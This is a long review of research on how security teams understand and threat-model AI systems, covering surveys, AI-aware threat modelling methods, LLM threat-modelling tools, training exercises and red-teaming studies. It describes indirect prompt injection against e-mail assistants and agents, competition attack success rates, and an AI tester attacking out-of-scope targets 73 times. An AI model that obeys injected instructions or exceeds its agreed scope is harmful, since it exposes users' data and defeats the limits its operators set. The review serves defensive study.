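*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 82% said they knew machine learning, 34.5% security, and 28.7% adversarial machine learning; 17.3% said they knew all three. People with more prior knowledge, especially of adversarial machine learning, were more concerned about individual attacks. As a check, the survey included a made-up attack, which respondents rated clearly less relevant than the real ones, though some still reported high concern about it. Several people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or thought the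 topic was irrelevant to them, so the sample probably overstates what practitioners knew.

Generative AI has since made the subject much more familiar to security staff. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. The researchers showed them five risks of language models and deliberately left out prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept raising both. The participants were not typical of security staff, since the researchers advertised a study about language models and accepted only people who had used them. Still, in 2020 one of Kumar and colleagues' interviewees had said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

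### A survey of twelve professionals

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and reported that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. The data in the paper's appendix do not support this contrast.

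They measured concern by how relevant respondents thought security was to machine learning. The answers divide by security education as follows.

| Answer | Security education (7 people) | No security education (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely relevant | 1 | 3 |
| Moderately relevant | 6 | 1 |
| Relevant, but with no interdependence | 0 | 1 |

People without a security education were more likely to choose the strongest answer, so even a real association would not mean that security training makes people more concerned.

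Kakkad and colleagues also miscalculated the p-value for the relationship between education and answers. They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test keeps the row and column totals fixed, assumes that education and answers are unrelated, and calculates the probability of every possible table. The p-value is the total probability of the observed table and every other table that is equally likely or less likely. Kakkad and colleagues reported only the probability of the observed table, which is 28/792, or 0.035. Including the other tables gives a p-value of 57/792, or 0.072, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

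| Background | Figure in the paper | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Machine learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |
| Years of security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |

Security education and machine learning education come out almost the same, and the apparent effects of security experience and privacy education vanish.

Even a correct test could not have shown much with 12 people. Five of them (42%) had encountered a security vulnerability in a machine learning project. If they had been a random sample, the true share among all such professionals could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 72%. But the sample was not random, because the researchers recruited participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for their university's alumni. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that the group is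 too small to represent the industry.

The written answers are more useful, as examples of how practitioners think. Some respondents suggested that companies protect their models by hiring attackers to try to break them, and others suggested training the engineers. Of the STRIDE threat categories, respondents worried most about information disclosure and tampering, and least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. That ranking makes sense for a model that only classifies data, but it fits an AI agent poorly because attackers can abuse the agent's permissions. None of the 12 respondents mentioned learning from capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles), and the researchers later tried some on students.

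### The industry surveys of 2026

Security companies have surveyed far more people, but their questions often mix three activities: defending against attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing messages; using AI in security work, such as sorting alerts; and threat modelling the organisation's own AI systems. A team can be good at the first two without knowing that its e-mail assistant may follow instructions contained in a newsletter.

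Four surveys supply many of the figures in circulation. *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* announces the results of a survey by Cobalt, a penetration testing company. Pentera, which sells automated security testing, published the *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), and Darktrace, which sells AI-based defences, published *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The fourth survey is from the SANS Institute (2026), which trains security professionals, and 14 technology companies sponsored it.

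| Survey | Respondents | Question or statement | Result | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 450 security professionals | Whether they can keep up with the security implications of AI adoption | 51% positive, down from 64% in 2025 | Mixed |
| Pentera | 300 security executives at US companies with 3,000 or more employees | "What are your 2 biggest barriers to securing your AI ecosystem today?" | 50% chose lack of internal expertise | Own AI systems |
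| Darktrace | Security professionals in several countries | "We are NOT adequately prepared for AI-powered threats" | 46% agreed, against 45% in 2025 and 60% in 2024 | Attackers who use AI |
| SANS Institute | 536 practitioners, with a separate module for 57 leaders | Whether AI has changed the team's training requirements | 73% said yes, up from 51% in 2025 | Mostly AI in security work |

Cobalt's 13-point fall is too large to be sampling error alone, since the margin of error on the change would be about 6 points with 450 random respondents each year. But the question may have changed. *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that 64% called themselves "well equipped to address all security implications of genAI", whereas the 2026 announcement describes confidence in keeping up with AI adoption. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025)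 adds that the other 36% said demand for generative AI had outpaced their security team, so respondents probably had to choose between two statements. In the same survey, 74% expressed confidence in their adaptation to generative AI. The two wordings therefore produced figures 10 points apart in the same sample, a gap nearly as large as the later fall.

Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks worried more about them. A team that has just learned about prompt injection might therefore feel less prepared than it did the year before, so lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean less skill.

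Pentera's question is the most relevant of the four because it concerns the respondents' own AI systems. It shows how executives rank their problems, but not how many companies lack expertise. Each respondent could choose only two barriers, so an executive whose team knew nothing about AI attacks might still have chosen poor visibility of AI use (48%) and a lack of dedicated tools (36%). Unclear methods for testing AI security, chosen by 30%, partly reflect a lack of expertise. Only 17% chose limited budget. If these answers are accurate, many large American companies could pay for outside help and have a reason to want it.

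Pentera's questions about testing show how easily the three activities get mixed up. When Pentera asked executives which AI-related scenarios their offensive security programmes covered, 96% named at least one, but the options included AI-written phishing, which is an attack on employees. When it asked where they direct penetration testers, 52% named their AI systems.

Darktrace's main figure is about attackers who use AI, and it has barely changed since 2025. Darktrace also found that 92% of respondents were concerned about the security implications of AI agents in their workforce. This finding is closer to the third activity, but it doesn't measure whether respondents can analyse an agent.

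SANS reports that 61% of practitioners use AI in red team work, up from 33% in 2025. This figure can mislead because it includes people who use AI to attack ordinary systems and may never have attacked an AI system. SANS also found that 78% of organisations had confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks. *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) lists deepfakes, phishing and attacks on AI models among the most common types. A team would learn much about threats to its own assistant only from the attacks on AI models.

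None of the four studies included questions on whether a team had made a threat model of an AI system, or who had taught the team to make one. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that little is known about whether practitioners accept the threat modelling methods designed for AI, or how much effort it takes to fit them into existing work.

### What the sponsors gain from a skills gap

All four organisations sell something that a worried security team might buy. SANS offers a course on penetration testing of AI systems, and Darktrace sells "AI-driven countermeasures". In Darktrace's list of obstacles to defending against AI-powered threats, insufficient knowledge and skills came first with an average score of 3.26 out of 5, and insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures came second with 3.23. The difference of 0.03 points is so small that the order is not very informative. The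 year before, a shortage of personnel came first.

The sponsors' interest shows most clearly in the headlines. Cobalt's 2025 announcement said in its subtitle that about two-thirds of security professionals weren't ready for generative AI, but its own figure was that 64% said they were well equipped. An article in The Hacker News, written by a Pentera employee, opened by claiming that a majority of security leaders were struggling to defend AI systems with unsuitable tools and skills. But in Pentera's survey, 55% of executives said their AI systems had the same level of controls as the rest of their IT, and 44% said AI security was behind.

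Bias in the companies' surveys is more likely to come from the choice of questions and the way the sponsor presents the answers than from invented results, of which there is no sign. Cobalt and Pentera both used outside research firms to collect the answers, and Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) describes its survey as double-blind, with equal numbers of leaders and practitioners. Researchers based mostly at universities and research institutes also found a shortage of knowledge in 2022, although Lukas Bieringer, a joint first author of both studies from that year, worked at QuantPi, which sells AI testing. Together, these sources are fairly good evidence that a knowledge gap exists, but not of how large it is in 2026.

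The shortage may extend to the outside testers a company would hire. Business Wire's *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, another Cobalt announcement, reports that 23% of security leaders complained that penetration testers lacked the specialised knowledge modern systems require. Cobalt was criticising its competitors, but the complaint is plausible because outside testers largely come from the same profession as the staff they are supposed to help.

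### Possible causes

A common explanation is that people study either security or machine learning. The survey by Grosse and colleagues fits this reasonably well: 30.2% of respondents knew both fields, or about 37% of those who knew machine learning. But the sample consisted mainly of machine learning practitioners, so it can't show how many security professionals understand models. The best evidence on security professionals is still Kumar and colleagues' six-year-old finding that only five of 28 organisations had working knowledge of the attacks. The link between knowledge and concern suggests that teaching would change what people notice, but it could also exist because worried people choose to learn more.

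Split ownership is another possible explanation. An AI assistant may involve a product team, a data team, the IT department and a supplier, and each can assume that another has considered the attacks. In Pentera's survey, 56% of executives said several teams shared responsibility for AI security, 20% gave it to the security team alone, and 6% relied on an outside provider. The interviews by Kumar and colleagues and by Bieringer and colleagues include clear examples of people passing the problem on. These findings show that responsibility is divided, but not that companies that divide it know less. Sharing it might even help with threat modelling, which needs people who understand different parts of a system, if someone has the job of bringing them together.

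Security teams also learn from incidents, but for years they had few. When Grosse and colleagues asked whether anyone had got around respondents' AI systems, only five of the 139 respondents described something that counted as an attack on machine learning, and two of those five doubted that it was deliberate. Organisations that reported such experiences had more defences in place (p = 0.012), which is consistent with incidents prompting action. Organisation size made no significant difference.

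This explanation is weaker in 2026. One in five respondents to Cobalt's survey reported that their organisation had a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 57%. Pentera found that AI systems were among the assets affected at 18% of the companies that reported a break-in, or about 40. Neither figure separates attacks on a model from ordinary intrusions that happened to reach one.

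Security teams may not learn more as incidents increase. The 18% who were unsure may have lacked the logs or the knowledge to tell. Companies also publish little about what went wrong. For example, press accounts of the Binance theft left out how the attackers misused the AI tool, which another company would need to know for its own threat model.

Finally, training goes out of date because the products change quickly. Kumar and colleagues gave their interviewees a list of 11 attacks in 2020, and Grosse and colleagues used the most relevant ones in their survey two years later. These included poisoning, copying a model and altering inputs to cause wrong answers. Prompt injection, now first on the OWASP list, was not among them. A security engineer who knew all 11 attacks in 2022 would still have had to learn about prompt injection, the main threat to an e-mail assistant.

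The rise in the SANS figure for changed training requirements, from 51% to 73% in a year, is consistent with this. However, SANS attributes the new requirements to the work of overseeing and integrating AI, so much of the extra training may be about using AI tools safely. The operations staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed had evidently kept up with the new vocabulary. Staff can learn in a few minutes that prompt injection exists, but they need practice to trace what an injected instruction could reach in a particular company's systems. In Pentera's survey, 82% of companies had AI only in selected teams or pilot projects, so many security teams have had little to practise on.

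## Trials of threat modelling methods and training

A security team that has never analysed an AI system could try to manage without outside help by adopting a threat modelling method made for AI, using a tool that suggests threats, or sending its engineers on a course. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on a small scale. Hardly any of them measured how many real threats an ordinary team finds with and without these aids, which is what a manager would most want to know.

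### How much analysts miss with STRIDE

Analysts who use STRIDE overlook threats even in conventional software. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. In the third year, the other 16 analysed a similar system that already had access controls. The researchers concluded that STRIDE is not difficult to learn, but takes a relatively long time to apply and leaves many threats undetected. Professionals might have missed fewer threats, although the students were motivated and had chosen the course.

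*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 15 employees at two automotive companies. One company made trucks, and its staff did threat analysis every day. The other was smaller and tested self-driving technology, and its staff considered themselves security novices. In each company, one team used STRIDE and another used a variant called eSTRIDE. A STRIDE team works through the whole diagram of the system and ranks the threats at the end. An eSTRIDE team first decides which data or software matters most, then follows it through the diagram from source to destination, skipping the kinds of threat that could not seriously harm it.

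Teams using either method found the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. This is encouraging for companies without specialists, but the finding comes from four teams, and the experts and novices analysed different systems. The novices also knew their own system well, and neither system used generative AI.

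A team applying eSTRIDE to the e-mail assistant would start with something valuable, such as the bank details in the mailbox, and trace everywhere they can go. One path runs through the language model and out through the sending function, which would give the team reason to ask why the assistant can send mail at all. The team would still need to know that a sentence in a newsletter can cause the assistant to send the details out.

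In-house threat modelling also takes time. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) recorded 45 hours of work by threat modelling experts on one project, even though everyone involved already knew the process. Beginners would probably need longer.

### Three methods made for AI

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried three AI-aware methods on the small company's e-mail and report system described earlier. They searched the literature in June 2025, found eight suitable papers among 337 candidates, and chose three methods published in 2024:

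- The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to four groups of assets (data, model, environment and process) and suggests defences for each.
- ADMIn, short for "attacks on dataset, model and input", lists known attacks on each of those three targets.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific items, such as prompts and pre-trained models, to the data flow diagram. It is the only one of the three with its own software, which suggests threats from MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange.

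The system uses language models that the company rents through Microsoft Azure. It reads e-mails and PDF attachments, checks messages for problems such as duplicates, prepares customer records, registers customers, writes reports and displays dashboards. The researchers analysed four processes that use AI and the 11 data flows in and out of them. Like the e-mail assistant, this system combines text from outsiders with confidential data, so an attacker could send it malicious text to try to steal that data.

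The researchers applied each method themselves and compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not identified | All 4 processes | All 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | All 4 processes and 3 outgoing flows |
| Data and model poisoning | All 4 processes and all 5 incoming flows | All 4 processes and all 5 incoming flows | All 5 incoming flows and 3 outgoing flows |
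| Unbounded consumption | PDF processing and report writing | PDF processing and report writing | PDF processing and report writing |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Not identified | Not identified | Not identified |

The tenth category, weaknesses in the databases that applications search on a model's behalf, did not apply to this system. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the other nine, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three.

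A threat modelling method's catalogue can go out of date, just as an engineer's training can. The AI-as-a-Service framework's catalogue has no entry for prompt injection. It combines STRIDE with attacks that researchers had already studied on older kinds of machine learning, such as poisoning a model, copying it, or working out what data it learned from. It does include evasion, in which an attacker manipulates an input to change a model's behaviour. An analyst who already knew about prompt injection might well have recorded it as evasion, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues matched threats to OWASP categories only where the correspondence was clear. Without that knowledge, an analyst would have had little reason to look for instructions in a PDF.

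Excessive agency is harder to find with any of these methods because it comes from the organisation's own developers granting too many permissions, not from an attack, and it does damage only when something else goes wrong. Analysts who go through a list of attacks on data, models and inputs are never prompted to ask whether a process needs its permissions. Supply chain threats are also missing, because none of the methods has a catalogue or a set of diagram symbols that covers third-party software libraries and similar components, so these never appear in the diagrams. The researchers' focus on four processes may also have hidden some threats, since improper handling of a model's output often happens in the next process.

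For the e-mail assistant, ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would probably have led a team to identify prompt injection, but not the risk posed by the assistant's permission to send mail. A good engineer might think of that risk anyway after asking what an injected instruction could do.

### What the developers thought of the results

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the three analyses and rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every criterion, especially for identifying threats specific to generative AI and for the low effort it seemed to require. They gave all three methods their lowest ratings for threats that involve human behaviour.

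The developers also rated the AI-as-a-Service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and threats they would have missed. This is odd because ADMIn identified prompt injection and the framework did not, yet the developers consistently named prompt injection among the most valuable threats in the report. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because much of it concerns attacks on a company's own models, which this company doesn't have, and because the other two methods describe threats in more detail. If so, the ratings depend partly on how useful the write-up was, which makes them a poor substitute for counting threats.

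One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own" about data leaking through cloud services. This is believable, but it can't be checked because the team had not made its own threat model first.

University researchers, rather than the developers, applied the methods. They kept the team informed and delivered a report, much as in a small outside engagement. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can tell a team something new than that the team could have found it with the same method. It also ended before anyone could see whether the company changed its system. The developers said that to adopt a method they would need checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership and a link to their ticketing system.

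Newer methods are appearing faster than trials of them. *Why PHANTOM-B?* promotes a list of eight threats to language models, to be used like STRIDE. It argues, reasonably, that a list of common vulnerabilities cannot show a team how its own architecture will fail. Its promoters say they developed and validated the PHANTOM-B list with large cloud companies and financial institutions. A side-by-side trial in which a company's engineers analysed one of their real systems would be more convincing.

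### Language models as threat modelling aids

A language model can supply knowledge that a team lacks, since its training data usually includes the public catalogues of attacks. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed a tool that collects a company's design documents and earlier threat models, passes the relevant parts to a language model along with lists such as STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS, and checks the quality of the threats the model returns. In an informal first experiment, they described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. It responded with questions that a team with no experience might not have known how to answer: which framework to use, and whether to analyse the whole system or one component.

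A year later, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compared ThreMoLIA, running GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates threats from a data flow diagram using STRIDE. The test applications were AzureGoat, a cloud application, and VulnBank, a mock bank with an AI customer support agent, both deliberately built with flaws for training. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one suggested threat described it or the condition that makes it exploitable.

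| Application | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA, first run | ThreMoLIA, best result | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 46 | 58 | 35 |
| Both | 70 | 53 (76%) | 65 (93%) | 39 (56%) |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in VulnBank's AI support agent, while ThreMoLIA's best result covered all ten. ThreMoLIA also covered 48 of the other 53 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA's best result merges two configurations that had extra project documentation, so its first run is a fairer comparison with a single run of Microsoft's tool.

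The score counts only the flaws a tool covers, so a tool that suggests hundreds of threats is not penalised for the irrelevant ones. Adamov and colleagues remove invented threats with an automatic check and treat the rest as valid, even if they match no known flaw. This is defensible in principle, but someone still has to read the list and decide which threats to act on. GPT-5 may also have been trained on material about both applications, though the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk. The tool's own developers ran the test, with no human analysts for comparison.

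Studies that did compare language models with people were less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models, produced by six tools for two systems that use biometric authentication, with threats found by human novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were particularly weak at finding the threats experts had found. The wording of the instructions affected the results about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying model. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their results lacked the depth and reliability of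 experts' threat models.

Other studies set models the easier task of assigning STRIDE categories to a threat that a person has already described. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave five commercial models six threats to 5G mobile networks. The models tended to overlook knock-on effects. For example, they labelled eavesdropping as information disclosure but rarely added that an eavesdropper could replay what they had recorded to pose as someone else or tamper with traffic. Some of the models' errors are debatable, though. All five classified the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, which counted against them because the answer key listed only the resulting disclosure of user data. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that other classifications may be valid.

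Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, used the same six threats to test 52 configurations of eight small open models. They scored each configuration by F1, which combines correct labels (TP), wrong labels (FP) and missed labels (FN), and reduced the score in proportion to the share of unusable answers:

Penalised F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) × (1 − share of unusable answers)

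The best configuration scored 68.75%, with 11 correct labels, 7 wrong ones, 3 missed and no unusable answers. The answer key contains 14 of the 36 possible labels, so assigning all six categories to every threat would score 56%. Only 8 of the 52 configurations did better than that. Models with extra training on telecommunications or security texts did not consistently beat general ones, and none of the models' answers ever indicated uncertainty.

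These models had 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the leading commercial ones. The result matters mainly to a company that wants to run a small model on its own machines to keep its design documents private. It is weak evidence of how well a strong model can find threats.

Teams also need to rank and check the threats they find. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with human experts, and found that the models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average. If a model rates every risk lower by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a team that uses the model's scores and accepts every risk below a fixed score would accept more risks than the experts would.

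*GARAGE* (2026), which tested automatic generation of attack scenarios for vehicles, found that a language model was good at proposing initial scenarios. The model was much weaker on steps that depend on how the target is built, covering only 15% of those in which an attacker gets malicious code to run. The study leaves technical verification and prioritisation to experts. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that starts from source code, so it doesn't depend on someone drawing a good diagram. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application, which is a lot for an inexperienced team to verify. Its quality scores, 0.63 to 0.68 for threats, attack trees and defences, came mainly from a panel of language models, with human experts settling disputed cases.

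The models named in these trials are all more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so current tools may do considerably better. They probably already solve the simplest version of the problem, in which nobody on the team has heard of prompt injection. A team that relies on such a tool still has to give it accurate information about the system and judge which suggestions matter.

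### Hands-on training

Training could improve that judgement, but studies so far mostly measure whether students enjoyed it or felt more confident. After their survey of professionals, Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two hacking puzzles about machine learning and 15 minutes to solve each. Ten of the students specialised in information security, and nearly all had solved such puzzles before.

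In the first puzzle, students typed sentences into a small text classifier until it recognised six product categories with more than 80% confidence. The puzzle shows how new data changes a model but involves no attack. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would misunderstand orders for a particular cookie. Twelve students solved the first puzzle. None solved the second, although 53% said that 15 minutes was enough time for it.

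Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security, and more thought that puzzles were a good way to learn about machine learning. Their already high interest in the subject did not change. Kakkad and colleagues did not test whether the students could recognise a poisoning attack in another system, and the only direct measure of skill at attacking a model was the puzzle that nobody solved. The chatbot also used an older kind of classifier, so the students got no practice with prompt injection.

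A more recent exercise covered excessive agency, which all three methods in the Díaz Ferreyra trial had failed to identify. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes teaching cybersecurity students to assess "skills", add-ons that give an AI agent instructions for a task, mostly in ordinary language. Each of the three examples included harmless code, and the danger came from what the instructions and settings allowed the agent to do. One let the agent act without asking the user each time, another had it add text to its own standing instructions, and the third kept it running after the user had finished.

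Students first decided by themselves whether to approve each skill, reject it or require changes, then ran an automatic scanner and reconsidered. Many already knew how to review code, and when they found nothing wrong with a skill's code, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. A security engineer who reviews an AI assistant as if it were ordinary software could easily make the same mistake.

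Of the 22 students, 11 answered surveys before and after the exercise. Their average confidence in applying an audit procedure to a skill rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5, and their confidence in deciding what should happen before someone installs one rose from 3.3 to 4.4. Wen and colleagues treat these figures as self-reported confidence, not measured learning. They also note that the decision was already what students felt most confident about before the class, when they did not yet know what to check.

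The students' written answers are somewhat better evidence. Before the exercise, only one respondent mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six said an audit should cover the agent's behaviour as well as its code. However, the students had just spent two class sessions hearing this, and the researchers did not collect the worksheets that would have shown whether their decisions improved. The materials are free and the exercise takes two sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, so a company could try it with little expense or time and collect the worksheets.

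Neither study had a control group, and there seems to be no published controlled trial of training in AI threat modelling. Such a trial would not be hard to run. Researchers could randomly assign engineers to take a course immediately or later, then give everyone the diagram of an unfamiliar application with known flaws, such as VulnBank. They would count the flaws each group found and the false alarms it raised, and repeat the test with another application a few months later. A third group could use a tool such as ThreMoLIA without taking the course, and a fourth could work with an outside specialist.

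## Experiments comparing human experts, crowds and automated testers

A company that has its own security team, or has already paid for one test, will want to know what a second group of testers would add and whether software could add the same. Researchers have studied both questions by giving many testers the same target and comparing their results. In some experiments the target was a language model, which participants attacked by writing messages. In others it was an ordinary computer network, with AI among the testers.

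### Manual and automated attacks on Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of records from the site's 30 language model challenges, covering 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. The researchers all work at Dreadnode, the security company that runs Crucible.

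Only 1.97% of the attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. They solved 47.6% of the challenges they attacked only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used any automation. In the second group, they solved 76.9% when they used automation alone and 63.1% when they mixed automated and manual sessions.

Much of this gap may come from persistence, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged 8. The researchers' first sorting rule also labelled any session of ten messages or fewer as manual, so someone who sent three messages and lost interest counted as a manual failure. Users chose their own method too, and people who can write an attack program probably know more about attacks. However, users had more reason to automate the hardest challenges, which should have lowered automation's success rate. A fairer test would assign the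 method at random and give everyone the same number of hours.

Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, against 11.6 for automated ones, partly because people rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve quickly by hand. But two of the examples show different strengths. One user got the secret on the twelfth message by disguising the request as a guessing game. In another challenge, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, far more than most people would make by hand.

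Mulla and colleagues recommend having people come up with lines of attack and software try variations on them. This is sensible advice, although in their data the mixed approach did worse than automation alone. Users may have turned to automation after failing by hand, which would leave the mixed group with more of the difficult cases.

### Red-teaming competitions

Competitions attract far more people than a company could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran with the security company Gray Swan in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the agent played a medical clerk, and participants had to make it reveal another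 patient's records.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model on every kind of target behaviour. The headline success rate of 12.7% is per session, which can contain several attempts; the rate per attempt was about 3.4%. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. An e-mail assistant that reads newsletters from strangers is exposed to hidden attacks.

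Gray Swan and its partners later ran a similar competition on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. An attack usually counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

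Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. A model that survives 500 attempts may therefore fail within the next 500. However, many successes reused the same idea, so there were far fewer separate weaknesses than successes.

Skill also mattered a great deal, and a few participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The researchers identified five attack templates that worked in several settings with only small changes, and four of these came from one person each. The most versatile template worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models, and a crowd of 463 might have missed it without the participant who invented it.

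The models a tester has practised on also matter. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. A client with a well-defended model should therefore ask which models a provider's testers have broken before.

The replays also help explain the low success rates. Attacks that had broken the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The 0.5% average therefore combines many messages that hardly ever work with a few that work quite reliably. Testers will usually learn more from trying a hundred different ideas than from sending one failed message a hundred more times.

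These percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Participants in the 2026 competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A criminal who sends a newsletter to a stranger's assistant knows much less. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks only, since a real attacker might also adapt over several turns. To estimate harm, a company would also need to know how often criminals try such attacks and how much each successful one costs it.

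As with Scale's violation rates, the success rate depends on the scoring rule. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and applied the papers' automated judges to identical outputs. They found that changing the judge could change the conclusion of a comparison between models.

### AI agents and professional penetration testers

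The best evidence on what an extra tester adds comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours attacking a university's computer science network of around 8,000 machines. Together the professionals found 49 different flaws, but none found more than 13, so a client who had hired only one of them would have missed at least 36. Two flaws appeared in most of the professionals' reports, while most of the others appeared in only one or two.

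The university already scanned its network every month and set deadlines for repairs, yet all ten outsiders found at least one critical flaw. This suggests outsiders can add to routine in-house work. It doesn't show that being outsiders made the difference, because the university's own staff did not get ten hours to attack the same network. None of the other experiments compared an organisation's own security team with an outside one either.

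Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents, including ARTEMIS, a system they built to coordinate several agents at once. One version found nine valid flaws and came second overall, outscoring nine of the ten professionals. The paper's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" and $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59. The $18 version came seventh, and only 55% of its reports were valid.

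The professionals and the automated tester, ARTEMIS, missed different vulnerabilities. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers could not open its page.

Those agents used models from 2025. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 40 penetration testers in pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI assistant. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a company-style network. The study also ran the same AI once on its own.

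| | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of accepted findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Found flaws in the internal network | 3 testers | 13 testers | No |
| Attacked targets outside the agreed scope | 2 testers | 15 testers | Yes, 73 times |

The AI alone found more flaws than the average tester in either group, but it never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept working on one application, while a tester who got stuck on the same application told her assistant to try another and got in. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor guide to how far an attacker could get. A tester without AI had the highest individual score overall, 158.

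Using the same AI also made the testers' work more alike. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two unassisted testers got in through a gateway, which no assisted tester managed to do. The unassisted group also found 16 flaws that the assisted group missed, 11 of them of high or critical severity.

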